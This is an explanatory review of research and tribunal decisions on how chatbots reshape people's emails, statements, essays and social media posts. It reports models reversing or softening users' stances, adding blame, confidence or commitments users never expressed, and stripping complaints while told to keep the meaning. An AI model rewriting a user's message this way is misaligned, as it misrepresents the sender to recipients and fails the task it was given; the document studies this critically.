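Employment tribunals are well placed to notice when a chatbot's account differs from a person's own, because witnesses submit a written statement and then answer questions about it. The Law Gazette reports the case of a woman who claimed that her employer had dismissed her for whistleblowing about mouldy cheese. She had apparently used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions, then added her own details. Employment Judge Adkinson found the documents "verbose and less focused", though they appeared relevant, while her spoken arguments were vague and not particularly relevant. He had a strong feeling that she was pursuing "a claim she does not understand and cannot personally justify when asked".

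This is good evidence that a chatbot can supply a legal argument its user can't explain, but weaker evidence of villainising. The judge accepted that she felt genuinely aggrieved, and he criticised the claim for its legal basis, not for inventing misconduct by her employer.

In *Warrener-Iglesias v Coretech Security Services Limited*, which Tughans' *AI in employment disputes* discusses, the tribunal tried to work out from the finished text which parts of the claimant's statement were his own material and which ChatGPT had added. It judged the parts that most obviously came from ChatGPT to be "mainly platitudes or bare assertions" and gave them less weight, partly because they weren't his own words. The passages about his life and activities appeared to be his own material in more formal language. ChatGPT might have prompted him to include some of it, since it "knows what boxes need to be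 ticked", but the tribunal compared this to a solicitor taking a client's instructions and did not penalize him.

Tughans also describes two Northern Ireland decisions in which tribunals responded differently to a party's use of AI. In *Humphrey v Martin*, a woman defending a claim without a lawyer admitted that AI had helped her set out her evidence. The tribunal held that this did not weaken its view of the evidence, because she had adopted the statement and nobody had raised specific concerns about its contents. In *Hegarty v NI Fire & Rescue Service*, the tribunal called the claimant's use of AI "disturbing" and his statement a "confusing meld of fact, opinion and legal argument". Irish Legal News' *Northern Ireland employment judge in AI warning* adds that he said he had used AI only to analyse the legal points. The AI got an important case wrong, and he mistakenly thought the case helped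 him.

In September 2026, Illingworth described how a woman without a lawyer, whose first language is Greek, used ChatGPT to write her witness statement in a sexual harassment case, and how the other side then used this against her. The story is based on the Employment Tribunals' *Miss E Kaloudi Tsikni v 1. Mr M Kontis 2. Alphakon Limited*, an order that Employment Judge Khan signed a year earlier, on 17 September 2025. The tribunal had already upheld six of her seven allegations of sexual harassment, and the respondents, the man she accused and a company, wanted it to reconsider. Among many other objections, they complained about her use of ChatGPT and her "alleged manipulation of the narrative".

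The tribunal refused the request. Judge Khan wrote that it knew the claimant had used AI to generate her statement and had taken this into account when weighing the evidence. For the harassment allegations, it recalled her to testify in Greek through an interpreter and also considered the accused man's own translations. It was satisfied that the respondents had ample opportunity to test her evidence.

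Most of her allegations succeeded after the tribunal heard her testify in her own language. The order doesn't compare that testimony with the statement, so it can't show whether ChatGPT exaggerated anything. But it also doesn't support the idea that ChatGPT invented her complaint.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has proposed a stricter rule for other courts. Witnesses would have to declare in their statements for hearings that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. Tughans notes that this fits poorly with *Humphrey* and *Warrener-Iglesias*, where the tribunals tolerated some rewriting. A ban on rephrasing would also have made things harder for a claimant who needed help with her English.

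### The request beside the draft

The evidence that chatbots add blame to workplace messages comes mainly from practitioners' reports, though a few tribunal decisions bear on it indirectly. This evidence makes the behaviour plausible, especially in grievances, but doesn't show how often it happens. Better evidence would need to include both the user's request and the chatbot's unedited first draft. Without both, it is unclear whether the chatbot added a phrase such as "once again" or the user asked for it.

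One first-hand account covers both the prompt and the resulting email, though it is not about villainising. In *Be careful using ChatGPT to write emails for you…*, Davies describes getting feedback on a proposal from a colleague who usually wrote warmly. This email was overly formal, full of long words and slow to get to the point. Davies was confused, then guessed that ChatGPT was involved and asked. The colleague laughed and sent her the prompt, which stated the colleague's concerns in a single line. Davies wholeheartedly agreed with them.

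## Added encouragement, confidence and optimism

Motivational rhetoric is added encouragement, optimism or declarations of commitment that contain no information from the user. The draft to Maria, for example, ended with a line about turning a setback into an opportunity. Much of this rhetoric is harmless, but the recipient will usually take it as the sender's own attitude.

### Courtesy and commitment

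Courtesies carry no information, but readers know they are conventional and discount them. When an email opens with "I hope you are well", the recipient doesn't conclude that the sender has been worrying about their health. "I am confident we can turn this around", however, is a claim the sender may have to defend. If the email is about keeping a client and the client later leaves, the recipient may ask why the sender was so confident.

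The invented examples below pair a courtesy with a motivational line that a chatbot might add to the same notes.

| User's notes | Courtesy | Motivational rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| "Got the new price list. Will reply next week." | "Thank you for sending this." | "We are excited to keep growing together." |
| "Can't do the Saturday shift." | "Sorry I can't help this time." | "I remain fully dedicated to the team's success." |
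| "Launch moves to June." | "Let me know if you have any questions." | "The extra time will make this our best launch yet." |

The supplier could reasonably read the first motivational line as a sign that the buyer will accept the new prices. The second makes it easier for the manager to ask about next Saturday. The third is a prediction, and the user may privately think the product is in trouble.

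Whether a friendly line is only a courtesy or adds a claim can depend on who receives it. "I look forward to working with you" is a courtesy in a first email to a new colleague, but a job candidate might take it as an offer. If a manager asks for a few lines to cheer up a team that has just lost a bid, encouragement is the purpose of the message, but a promise that the team will win the next bid would still be something the chatbot added.

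Employment Law Worldview reports that almost all AI-drafted grievances include the phrase "I remain committed to my role" near the end, after many pages that suggest the opposite. Others describe the employee as "committed to a constructive resolution", but the employee usually cannot explain what that means beyond general references to support or a safe working environment. "Almost all" is the impression of a lawyer who also uses the phrase to spot AI-drafted grievances.

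Some employees surely mean it, since a person can complain about a manager and still want to keep the job. But the blog mentions other complainants who are trying to leave on agreed terms without saying so. The chatbot has written that they want to stay, which is awkward if they later ask for a settlement.

### Tone in workplace emails

The most direct evidence about email comes from a game in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), in which people played an HR officer who deals with problems at a fictional company by email. In one scenario, a valued new software engineer asks for a private office, which the company gives only to managers above a certain level. The player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the engineer and judged whether each email succeeded. Several chatbots wrote emails for the same scenarios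 and rewrote some of the players' emails.

The researchers had another model score more than 600 emails for formality and for empathy, meaning how much an email tries to understand the recipient's concern and help with it. Its scores agreed well with those of human annotators. The chatbots' emails were mostly formal and empathetic. People's emails varied much more, and some were curt or dismissive. When chatbots rewrote the human emails, they moved them towards the same tone as their own, and the emails that started furthest from it changed the most.

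The tone seemed to work on GPT-4o, which judged the emails, though a human engineer might have judged them differently. Emails that people wrote themselves succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% and 54% for those written by the two best models. Human emails that a chatbot had rewritten sometimes did better than either.

An email can be sympathetic without promising that everything will turn out well, and refusing the engineer called for some warmth. The gap may also be exaggerated, because some of the curt emails came from players who were annoyed after failing repeatedly. But sympathy can easily turn into a commitment. If a chatbot added an offer of noise-cancelling headphones to a plain refusal, the sender would be expected to provide them. Nguyen and colleagues consider it less tactful to soften the refusal with small perks like these.

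This tone may be hard to switch off. The researchers asked one model, Qwen 3 30B, to rewrite chatbot emails with the lowest possible empathy and formality. It failed until they gave it blunt human emails to imitate. A larger or newer model might not need examples, but the failure would matter to a customer who wants to send a rude complaint after polite ones have failed.

### How the sender comes across

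Röttger and colleagues measured optimism and confidence more directly in their study of political paragraphs. Each writer responded to three propositions from a pool of 100 on British politics, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, the leading chatbots when it began in June 2025. The 10,017 readers, about ten per paragraph, rated paragraphs on 29 attributes, including the writer's apparent emotions, personality and income. The main results leave out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because people would be unlikely to send those chatbot versions.

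On 100-point scales, writers seemed more optimistic (+9.6), more hopeful (+9.1) and more confident (+7.8) with a chatbot's help. They also seemed friendlier (+4.5) and less angry (−3.7). The biggest change, which most writers would welcome, was that their paragraphs seemed more informative (+23.4). The three models had very similar effects overall, so the pattern doesn't seem specific to one company's product.

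The researchers compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the writer had used AI. This suggests that the chatbots were not just bringing out an optimism that the writers already felt and had expressed badly, although the comparison did not test that directly.

Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained the most, at 18.3 points, while those near the top gained only 2.6. Some of that difference may be chance, because a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would probably score better on any second attempt. Hesitation in an email often carries information. An employee who writes "I think we can probably make Friday" is giving a mild warning, and a chatbot that changes this to "We are on track for Friday" removes that warning.

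The larger shifts from ratings and bullet points matter for email because notes rarely have much tone. The office worker's two sentences about the March figures could come from someone who is furious, resigned or unbothered. The worker would probably let that feeling show when writing the email by hand. A full draft would at least give a chatbot a tone to copy, but with only notes it has to guess or stay neutral. If it tends towards hopeful confidence, that is the tone Maria will read.

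Email may be less vulnerable in one respect, because two sentences of notes can become a two-sentence email. When the chatbot had only a rating or bullet points, the researchers asked it for 100 to 150 words, and no model can write that much from a single number without making most of it up.

Studies that count emotional words in edited text have less consistent results. Abdulhai and colleagues found 37–54% more positive language in student essays after general revisions, but other kinds of emotional language increased too. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how models rewrite arguments, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 mostly moved texts towards a neutral tone. About 46% of the texts became noticeably more negative and 27% noticeably more positive, although the positive changes tended to be large. So chatbots don't make everything they edit more positive, and a finished argument may well become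 more neutral when they rewrite it.

### Trust and persuasion

Röttger and colleagues ran two further studies in June 2026 to test whether the more confident tone affected readers. They used pairs of paragraphs from the first study, each made up of a writer's own paragraph and the AI-assisted version that a chatbot had produced from the same person's bullet points. They chose the 200 pairs in which the chatbot had changed readers' impressions the most and the 200 in which it had changed them the least.

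In the first of these studies, 802 new readers played a game for small amounts of real money. For each paragraph, a reader had 20p and decided how much to give its author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and could send some of it back, so a larger gift indicated more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The difference was 2.49p where the chatbot had changed impressions the most and 0.58p where it had changed them the least.

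In the other, 7,996 readers gave their views on a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' views 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones. Again, the difference came from the heavily changed pairs, where it was 2.87 points. The lightly changed pairs showed no significant difference.

These results don't isolate the effect of optimism or confidence. The researchers sorted the pairs by the average change across 20 scales, which included clarity and informativeness, so readers may have trusted and believed the chatbot's versions because they were better written. The chatbot also tended to change impressions most where the person's own paragraph was weak and therefore easy to improve. The studies do establish that the texts that misrepresented their writers most also benefited them most, so a sender who checks only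 whether a draft works will have no reason to object.

The readers in these studies weren't warned that AI might be involved. Recipients at work sometimes suspect it, and then an added line can make them think less of the sender. University of Florida's *should you use ai to write work emails* describes a study in which Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon showed professionals an apology, a congratulatory message and a message correcting someone, all from AI tools. People who didn't know the messages came from AI saw them all as positive, while those who knew found most of them less sincere and caring.

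Coman and Cardon later asked professionals about congratulatory emails from a manager, telling them how much AI had helped. According to TUN's *Is Using AI for Workplace Communication Damaging Your Credibility?*, 83% considered the message sincere when AI had helped a little, but only 40–52% did when it had helped a lot. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* adds that managers risk their trustworthiness by using medium or high levels of AI help, even though people generally found the writing professional. Congratulations are an especially hard test because their value depends on the sender meaning them. But readers could have the same suspicion about "I remain committed to my role", even when an employee wrote it without help.

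### From political paragraphs to office email

A political paragraph argues for a position, so the task partly requires a confident tone. Many work emails only report something, and a chatbot may add less confidence to a delivery date than to an opinion on immigration. But added confidence about a delivery date could be more misleading, because a manager may plan around that date.

The readers were also strangers who saw only one paragraph. Maria has probably read hundreds of the worker's emails and might notice that this one sounds odd. Röttger and colleagues raise this point, and add that writers may check a text more carefully when they have more at stake. In their study, writers left the chatbot's paragraph unedited 77% of the time.

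For these reasons, the exact figures are a poor guide to email. The direction of the effect is more plausible, because Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly agreeable tone in emails with different models and a different task. However, companies have since replaced the models used in both studies, and newer ones may not show the same tendency.

### Whether newer models still do it

In 2024 the faults of chatbot prose were easy to find. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, asked eight trained creative writers to mark problems in paragraphs from language models and label them in their own words. The researchers merged about 50 labels into seven categories:

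- awkward word choice and phrasing
- poor sentence structure
- unnecessary or redundant exposition, which spells out what a reader could infer
- cliché
- lack of specificity and detail
- purple prose, meaning showy and overwritten language
- inconsistent tense

Eighteen writers edited 1,057 paragraphs from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Their 8,035 edits make up the LAMP corpus. Awkward phrasing accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The three models' paragraphs had similar faults in similar proportions, even though the prompt included instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

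Most of these faults don't affect what a sender seems to believe. Clichés and unnecessary exposition come closest to motivational rhetoric. The line about turning a setback into an opportunity is a cliché, and Maria can decide for herself how to feel about the delay. But more than three-quarters of the LAMP paragraphs were literary fiction, where nobody has to vouch for a sentence as they would in an email. The categories are also somewhat subjective. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, they agreed moderately well on which passages needed work but much less on what was wrong with them.

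Newer models use fewer of the old stock phrases. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 recent models 112 writing tasks, including 30 emails, and compared the emails with about 50,000 that staff at the energy company Enron had sent long before ChatGPT. The typical model used "hope this email finds you" and "do not hesitate" no more often than the Enron staff had. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found a similar decline in papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. Words people associate with AI, such as "delve", spiked in 2024, but most had fallen back by 2026.

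A model can stop using a phrase but keep the habit behind it. When Roongta and colleagues gave a model the same task up to ten times, it often began with the same five words. In email, these usually included a greeting and sometimes thanks, which are courtesies. *SlopBench* doesn't measure whether a model adds an attitude the user never expressed, so it can't show whether motivational rhetoric has declined. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that models' answers to open-ended prompts have become more alike over three years, which suggests new stock phrases may replace the old ones.

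Models from different companies also have different habits. For *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had leading models guess which company's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece and explain why. According to these explanations, Google's Gemini uses many intensifiers and clichés, OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims, and Claude treats opposing views charitably and tends to end quietly. If the same is true of email, Gemini would be the most likely of the three to oversell. However, the researchers kept only the traits that set one company's models apart, so an upbeat closing line would not appear in these profiles if every model added one.

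There is little direct evidence on the newest models. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) list canned empathy and inflated significance among the habits to measure, but they found few comparable measurements for the latest releases.

The best recent experiment found the opposite problem, too little confidence. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as a warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. When asked only to polish, the models added none. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT models from GPT-5.5 onwards added clearly more than the originals contained. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra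 added 1.3 per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude and DeepSeek added almost none. Asking for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers also produced many extra qualifications.

Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's versions against the full papers and judged most of the added qualifications redundant, although most of its outright retractions corrected real overstatements. In a small study, readers found the rewritten paragraphs harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain.

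Academic papers call for more caution than office emails, but the experiment suggests that the attitude a model adds can depend on what the user asks for. The office worker had no doubt about why the report was delayed. But if the worker asked for an email that Maria couldn't find fault with, a recent GPT model might write, "The late delivery does not by itself establish why the client report has moved to Monday."

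## Changed conclusions and softened criticism in edited text

A user who wants to avoid added blame or cheerfulness can write the whole message first and ask the chatbot only to edit it. This helps because a full draft leaves fewer gaps for the chatbot to fill, but the framing can still change. Suppose the office worker drafts: "Dan's team has been late twice this spring. I don't think we should rely on them for the April figures." An invented edit reads: "Given recent timing challenges, it may be worth exploring additional options for the April figures." The edit covers the same topics, but it omits that Dan's team was late and reduces the recommendation to a possibility, so Maria could read it and do nothing.

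The main studies of these changes used student essays, social media posts and online comments, so they are only indirect evidence about email. Their advantage over the lawyers' reports about grievances is that the researchers knew what they had asked the model to do and could compare its version with the original text.

### Essays edited by students and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues used essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars as if for a local newspaper. Each student then revised the essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a grammar check to a full expansion, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

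The students mostly made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all went in much the same direction. The researchers measured this with software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two versions of an essay shows that the meaning has moved but not what has changed, so the examples are more informative.

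In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison of perks and cons. The edited version still concludes that America is not ready for self-driving cars, but the reason it gives now supports the opposite conclusion. The reversal could be a slip, but the model also added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which assumes that the advantages are real and worth waiting for.

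GPT-5 mini softened another student's conclusion when asked to revise for grammar. The student thought self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance to society than a help, and wanted the effort to go into ordinary cars and driver education instead. In the edit, the cars are only likely to be a hindrance, and only "in the near term". The model also added a recommendation that "cautious, well-regulated testing" continue, which the student had not made. A reader would take it as the student's own view.

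In the draft of a third essay, a student was wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one, but saw some benefits. After the expert's feedback, the student opposed them more firmly, arguing that society should not popularize them. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision of the same draft, kept the student's refusal to buy one but supported their "continued development and careful integration".

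That revision also added blame. The essay opens with a car accident in which friends of the student's roommate swerved on a slippery road, hit a tree and were badly hurt. The student didn't say that the driver had done anything wrong. The next paragraph mentions tiredness, distraction and alcohol as things that affect drivers in general. GPT-5 mini turned them into causes of this accident, blaming it on the road, "impaired driving judgment, and a momentary lapse of attention". This is one sentence in one essay, so it can't show how often models do this. But the student's text and the model's are both available, which is rarely true of grievances, and the model clearly added the accusation. A model asked to revise an essay can reword it freely, but it shouldn't add claims about why someone crashed.

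The instructions were looser than their names suggest. For "minimal" edits, the researchers told the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but not the number of changes. For grammar edits, they told the models to revise the essay for grammar, without telling them to leave the rest alone. In the main comparison, the models also received the expert feedback given to the students, some of which concerned the students' claims and evidence. When the researchers left the feedback out, grammar edits by GPT-5 mini and Gemini moved the essays only about a third as far. Much of the change in the grammar edits may therefore come from models following the feedback, which people who ask a chatbot to fix their grammar usually don't provide.

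General revisions also made the essays more emotional. Negative words rose by 24–38%, and positive words rose too, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed either count by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues' introduction describes this as "roughly doubling", which overstates their figures. These counts don't show which side of the argument gained, since calling a student's opponent "reckless" and calling the student's own proposal "dangerous" would each add a negative word. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60%, and often cut personal reasons with them. "I like driving" is a weak argument about road safety, but it may have been the student's main objection.

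### Neutral essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly picked 55 of 100 people to write essays on money and happiness with help from a chatbot, GPT-4o mini. The other 45 wrote alone. Of the 55, 28 had the chatbot write less than 40% of their text, and the other 27 were heavy users. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neither.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a chatbot. If 30 in every 100 essays were neutral without a chatbot, for example, about 51 would be neutral with heavy use. Light users' essays were much closer to those of people who wrote without a chatbot, both in content and in how much the writers felt the essays were in their own voice.

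This doesn't establish that the chatbot talked people out of their opinions. The researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how heavily to use it, and someone with no strong view about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. The questionnaire before the task covered attitudes to writing and AI but not money, so there is no record of what the heavy users thought about money beforehand.

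Some of them also asked for a balanced essay. One gave the chatbot the thesis that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The chatbot wrote that thesis, so it can hardly have distorted the writer's position. Another asked for an objective opening, then a more subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both, but never stated a view, so the chatbot had no position to preserve. Neither essay is a clear example of unrequested framing, though both count towards the 68.9%.

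The closest thing to workplace writing in the study is a set of peer reviews, in which researchers assess each other's papers for a conference. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, each with one review that a detector classified as human and one that it classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The abstract incorrectly puts the difference at "a full point".

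The criticisms also differed. Human reviewers listed a lack of clarity among a paper's main weaknesses more than twice as often, while concerns that a method might not scale up appeared about twice as often in the AI-generated reviews. An author who got an AI-generated review might never learn that the paper was hard to follow. But nobody knows what the reviewers had typed. Some may have pasted in harsh notes that the chatbot softened, and others may have uploaded the paper and left the whole review to the chatbot.

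### Posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter instruction in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They told nine models to improve people's social media posts while "keeping the user's voice and meaning". The request was to improve a post, polish it or make it more engaging. LinkedIn had offered a similar feature for more than two years. Anyone can download eight of the models, which came from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen and GPT families. The ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

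The posts were tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In a second task, the models turned single-sentence arguments on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty, into posts. The researchers trained software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and compared the scores before and after.

All the models showed directional bias, meaning that their edits shifted texts, on average, towards one side of an issue. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every Twitter topic except atheism. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, different models tended to shift texts in the same direction, towards gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

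Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded posts that changed sides from their main analysis, reasoning that users would probably notice and not share them, and counted them separately. The table gives the percentage of edits that moved a post to the other side for four of the models.

| Model | Feminism: against → in favour | Feminism: in favour → against | Atheism: in favour → against | Atheism: against → in favour |
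|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 0.4% | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 1.2% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.0% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

If the errors were random, the models would turn feminist posts into anti-feminist ones about as often as the reverse. GPT-5.6 Luna did much better than the small open models, but it still reversed the stance of nearly one in five anti-feminist posts.

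Some of these reversals look like misreadings. A Ministral model turned a sarcastic post about cracking ice, tagged "#climatechangehoax", into an earnest warning tagged "#ClimateAction". Others are harder to excuse. One writer asked whether the country was really so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3 32B's version began, "Are we ready to embrace the power of experience?" The original is sexist, and many people would prefer the edit. But the user asked for a better version of the post, and the response could have raised an objection or declined the request.

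To find out whether models were adding their own opinions, the researchers also asked them to write a statement about each topic. These stated opinions correlated moderately with the bias in edited posts (r = .41), so they account for only about 17% of the variation in bias. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts less favourable to it. Asking a chatbot what it thinks of a colleague therefore won't tell someone much about how it will edit a complaint about that colleague.

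Tsirtsis and colleagues don't explain the atheism result. Models may make posts more positive about whatever the posts discuss. Many of the posts against atheism never mention it and are simply religious, so a warmer version reads as more religious. When a user wrote that Jesus wasn't real, Gemma 3 12B produced a post about how his story continues to inspire people. The same tendency would explain why that model moved posts in favour of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which would be odd if it had a consistent political agenda. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the bias against the death penalty.

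The scoring software is a weak point because no human readers checked whether the edited posts had changed their stance. The software agreed with the human labels on the original Twitter posts about 87% of the time, but it may mistake a cheerful tone for support. Some evidence suggests that it does track opinion. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 12B a political viewpoint to adopt, the bias shifted as expected, and the model's tendency to favour abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

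A small bias could also matter more if many people use the same model. The researchers simulated a social network in which 60% of users had Gemma edit their posts on abortion and everyone was influenced by what they read. In some versions, the average opinion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the bias the model first introduced. The simulation depends on assumptions about how people influence each other, and offices differ from social networks. But when a company gives all its staff the same writing assistant, many people there also send messages edited by one model.

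### What readers can no longer tell

An edit can preserve a message's conclusion but remove what the sender felt about it. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured how much of that feeling remains. They took messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness, distress and empathy, and gave them to four models with a request that many users might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

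The readers in this study were also models. Chen and Chen trained one to predict the human ratings from the original messages, then gave it the polished versions. Its toxicity scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.83 for the original comments, but at only 0.35 after Llama 3.1 8B had polished them. By this measure, Llama kept 42% of the toxicity signal, 67% of the politeness signal and 93% of the emotional intensity signal. Qwen3 14B kept 94% of the toxicity signal and almost all of the others.

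In one example, a hostile comment predicted that "some drunk moron will start another one soon", and Llama changed this to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The trained reader's toxicity score fell from 0.93 to 0.01. Most people would expect a polish to remove "moron", but this one also removed the person being blamed. In Entman's terms, it dropped both the cause and the moral evaluation, even though the user had asked the model to keep the meaning. The office worker's "nobody has been late" problem is the same change in a politer setting.

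Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. Chen and Chen had software translate the messages into German and back, which replaced 21% of the tokens but kept 92% of the toxicity signal. Llama replaced 36%, and its removals were selective. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any and repeated punctuation from 84%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Qwen3 14B changed just 10% of the tokens, which is probably the main reason it preserved so much.

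Polishing changed the most hostile comments far more than the mild ones, which made the two hard to tell apart. Chen and Chen told a second model that an AI had edited the messages and asked it to judge what the original writer felt, but it recovered only 6% of the lost toxicity signal. If the same is true of people, Maria could know that the worker used a chatbot and still be unable to tell whether the worker was mildly annoyed or close to resigning. Llama also declined to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity test, nearly all of them at the hostile end.

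These were small, freely available models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The gap between Llama and Qwen shows how much the results depend on the model, so ChatGPT or Claude might preserve more or less. Human readers may notice hints that a model misses, especially if they know the sender. Chen and Chen acknowledge that a study with human readers is still needed.

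Much of what disappeared was also worth removing. Someone who asks for a polish before sending a comment full of insults has probably authorized the chatbot to remove them. The edit becomes unrequested framing when it also removes the complaint. If the user had mentioned calling four times, "You people never answer the phone, this is a joke!!!" could become "I have called four times without an answer" and lose nothing important. "I would appreciate an update at your convenience" is much more polite, but it omits the complaint, and a company could reasonably give it low priority.

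### Polished dissent at work

In an office, softening would do the most damage to dissent, because an employee who objects to a decision needs the manager to notice the objection. The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (August 2026) describes someone who spends months working up the courage to challenge a bad decision and then has a chatbot smooth the wording. It suggests that a difficult message loses its force if anyone could have sent it.

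Despite the headline, the article draws on several studies rather than one, and none, as the article describes them, compared dissenting messages before and after polishing. One found that ChatGPT made writing tasks faster and improved the results. Two surveys of service and hotel employees reached opposite conclusions about whether awareness of AI makes people more or less willing to speak up. Another study found that employees were more willing to raise analytical concerns with an algorithmic manager than with a human one. A study of 500 US workers linked speaking up to whether the organization listens rather than to better AI.

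The most relevant research is Cardon and Coman's on sincerity. But their survey of more than 1,100 workers was about managers' messages to their staff, according to SciTechDaily's *How AI's Perfect Emails Can Backfire With Your Team*, and dissent usually goes from staff to managers. A manager who suspects that an employee's objection came from a chatbot might take it less seriously, or might care only whether it is right. The survey also concerns what readers think of the sender, and an objection could seem insincere even if the chatbot left its content intact.

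So the claim that polishing weakens dissent is plausible but untested. The nearest measurement is probably Chen and Chen's result for politeness, because it tested requests, which are more like work emails than abusive comments are. After Llama's polish, the rudest fifth of the requests seemed clearly more polite to the trained reader, while the politest fifth changed much less. A busy manager might well use rudeness as a rough guide to urgency. But an employee can object firmly without being rude, and the study didn't measure whether firm objections survive polishing.

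People also soften their own criticism. Tamme and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm that asked employees to fill in a survey and then discuss the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20–41% of 44 first sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee gave a favourable rating and then raised a serious concern. Even in the interviews, employees toned down their concerns and limited how far they went, although no chatbot had edited their words. A timid email about a bad decision may therefore reflect the sender's own caution, and only the original draft can show whether a chatbot softened it.

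Other users want their criticism softened. Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* (2025) reports that some women use chatbots to find a tone that colleagues won't consider too harsh or too soft. A woman who asks for a gentler version of "this plan will fail" probably doesn't want her conclusion changed to "this plan has many strengths", and she may not notice the change if the new version has the tone she wanted.

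### More neutral or more extreme

The findings seem to conflict. Heavy chatbot users wrote more neutral essays about money, but many edited posts expressed a stronger opinion than the originals. One feminist post, for example, went from 0.70 to 0.97 on the scale from against to in favour. Röttger and colleagues' political writers also seemed more confident with a chatbot's help. The findings on hostility appear to conflict too, since lawyers report that chatbots add it and Chen and Chen found that they remove it. The table compares what the people supplied and what they asked for.

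| Texts | What the person supplied | What the model had to do | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on money (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Sometimes only a question | Whatever the writer asked | More neutral essays among heavy users |
| Essays on self-driving cars (Abdulhai and colleagues) | A full draft, usually with an expert's feedback | Revise, correct or extend it | A shared direction, often towards cautious support |
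| Social media posts (Tsirtsis and colleagues) | A short post that took a side | Improve it and keep its meaning | A shift towards one side |
| Comments and requests (Chen and Chen) | A finished message, sometimes abusive | Polish it and keep its meaning | Less hostility and rudeness |
| Grievances (lawyers' reports) | Usually unknown | Probably write a formal complaint | Broader and more hostile accusations |

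The best-supported explanation for the first conflict is that a model pulls texts towards a particular position. A writer who already leans that way then seems more extreme, and a writer on the other side seems more neutral or even changes sides. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this by measuring posts from both sides of each topic, and found that the shifts went mostly one way. The essays about self-driving cars show both effects. One student had concluded that the benefits of the cars outweighed the drawbacks, and GPT-5 mini's general revision called deploying them "the responsible course". With the same instruction, the model revised the essay by the student who was wary of the cars to express a new willingness to support them.

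That can't fully explain the essays on money, because some heavy users gave the chatbot no position to change. A model given a broad question without the user's view may cover both sides. The two conversations described above fit this explanation, but it is still conjecture. Röttger and colleagues varied how much writers supplied and found that a full paragraph limited the changes. But even their shortest input was a number showing how far the writer agreed, so the model always had the writer's position. A proper test would give a model the same question with and without the user's opinion.

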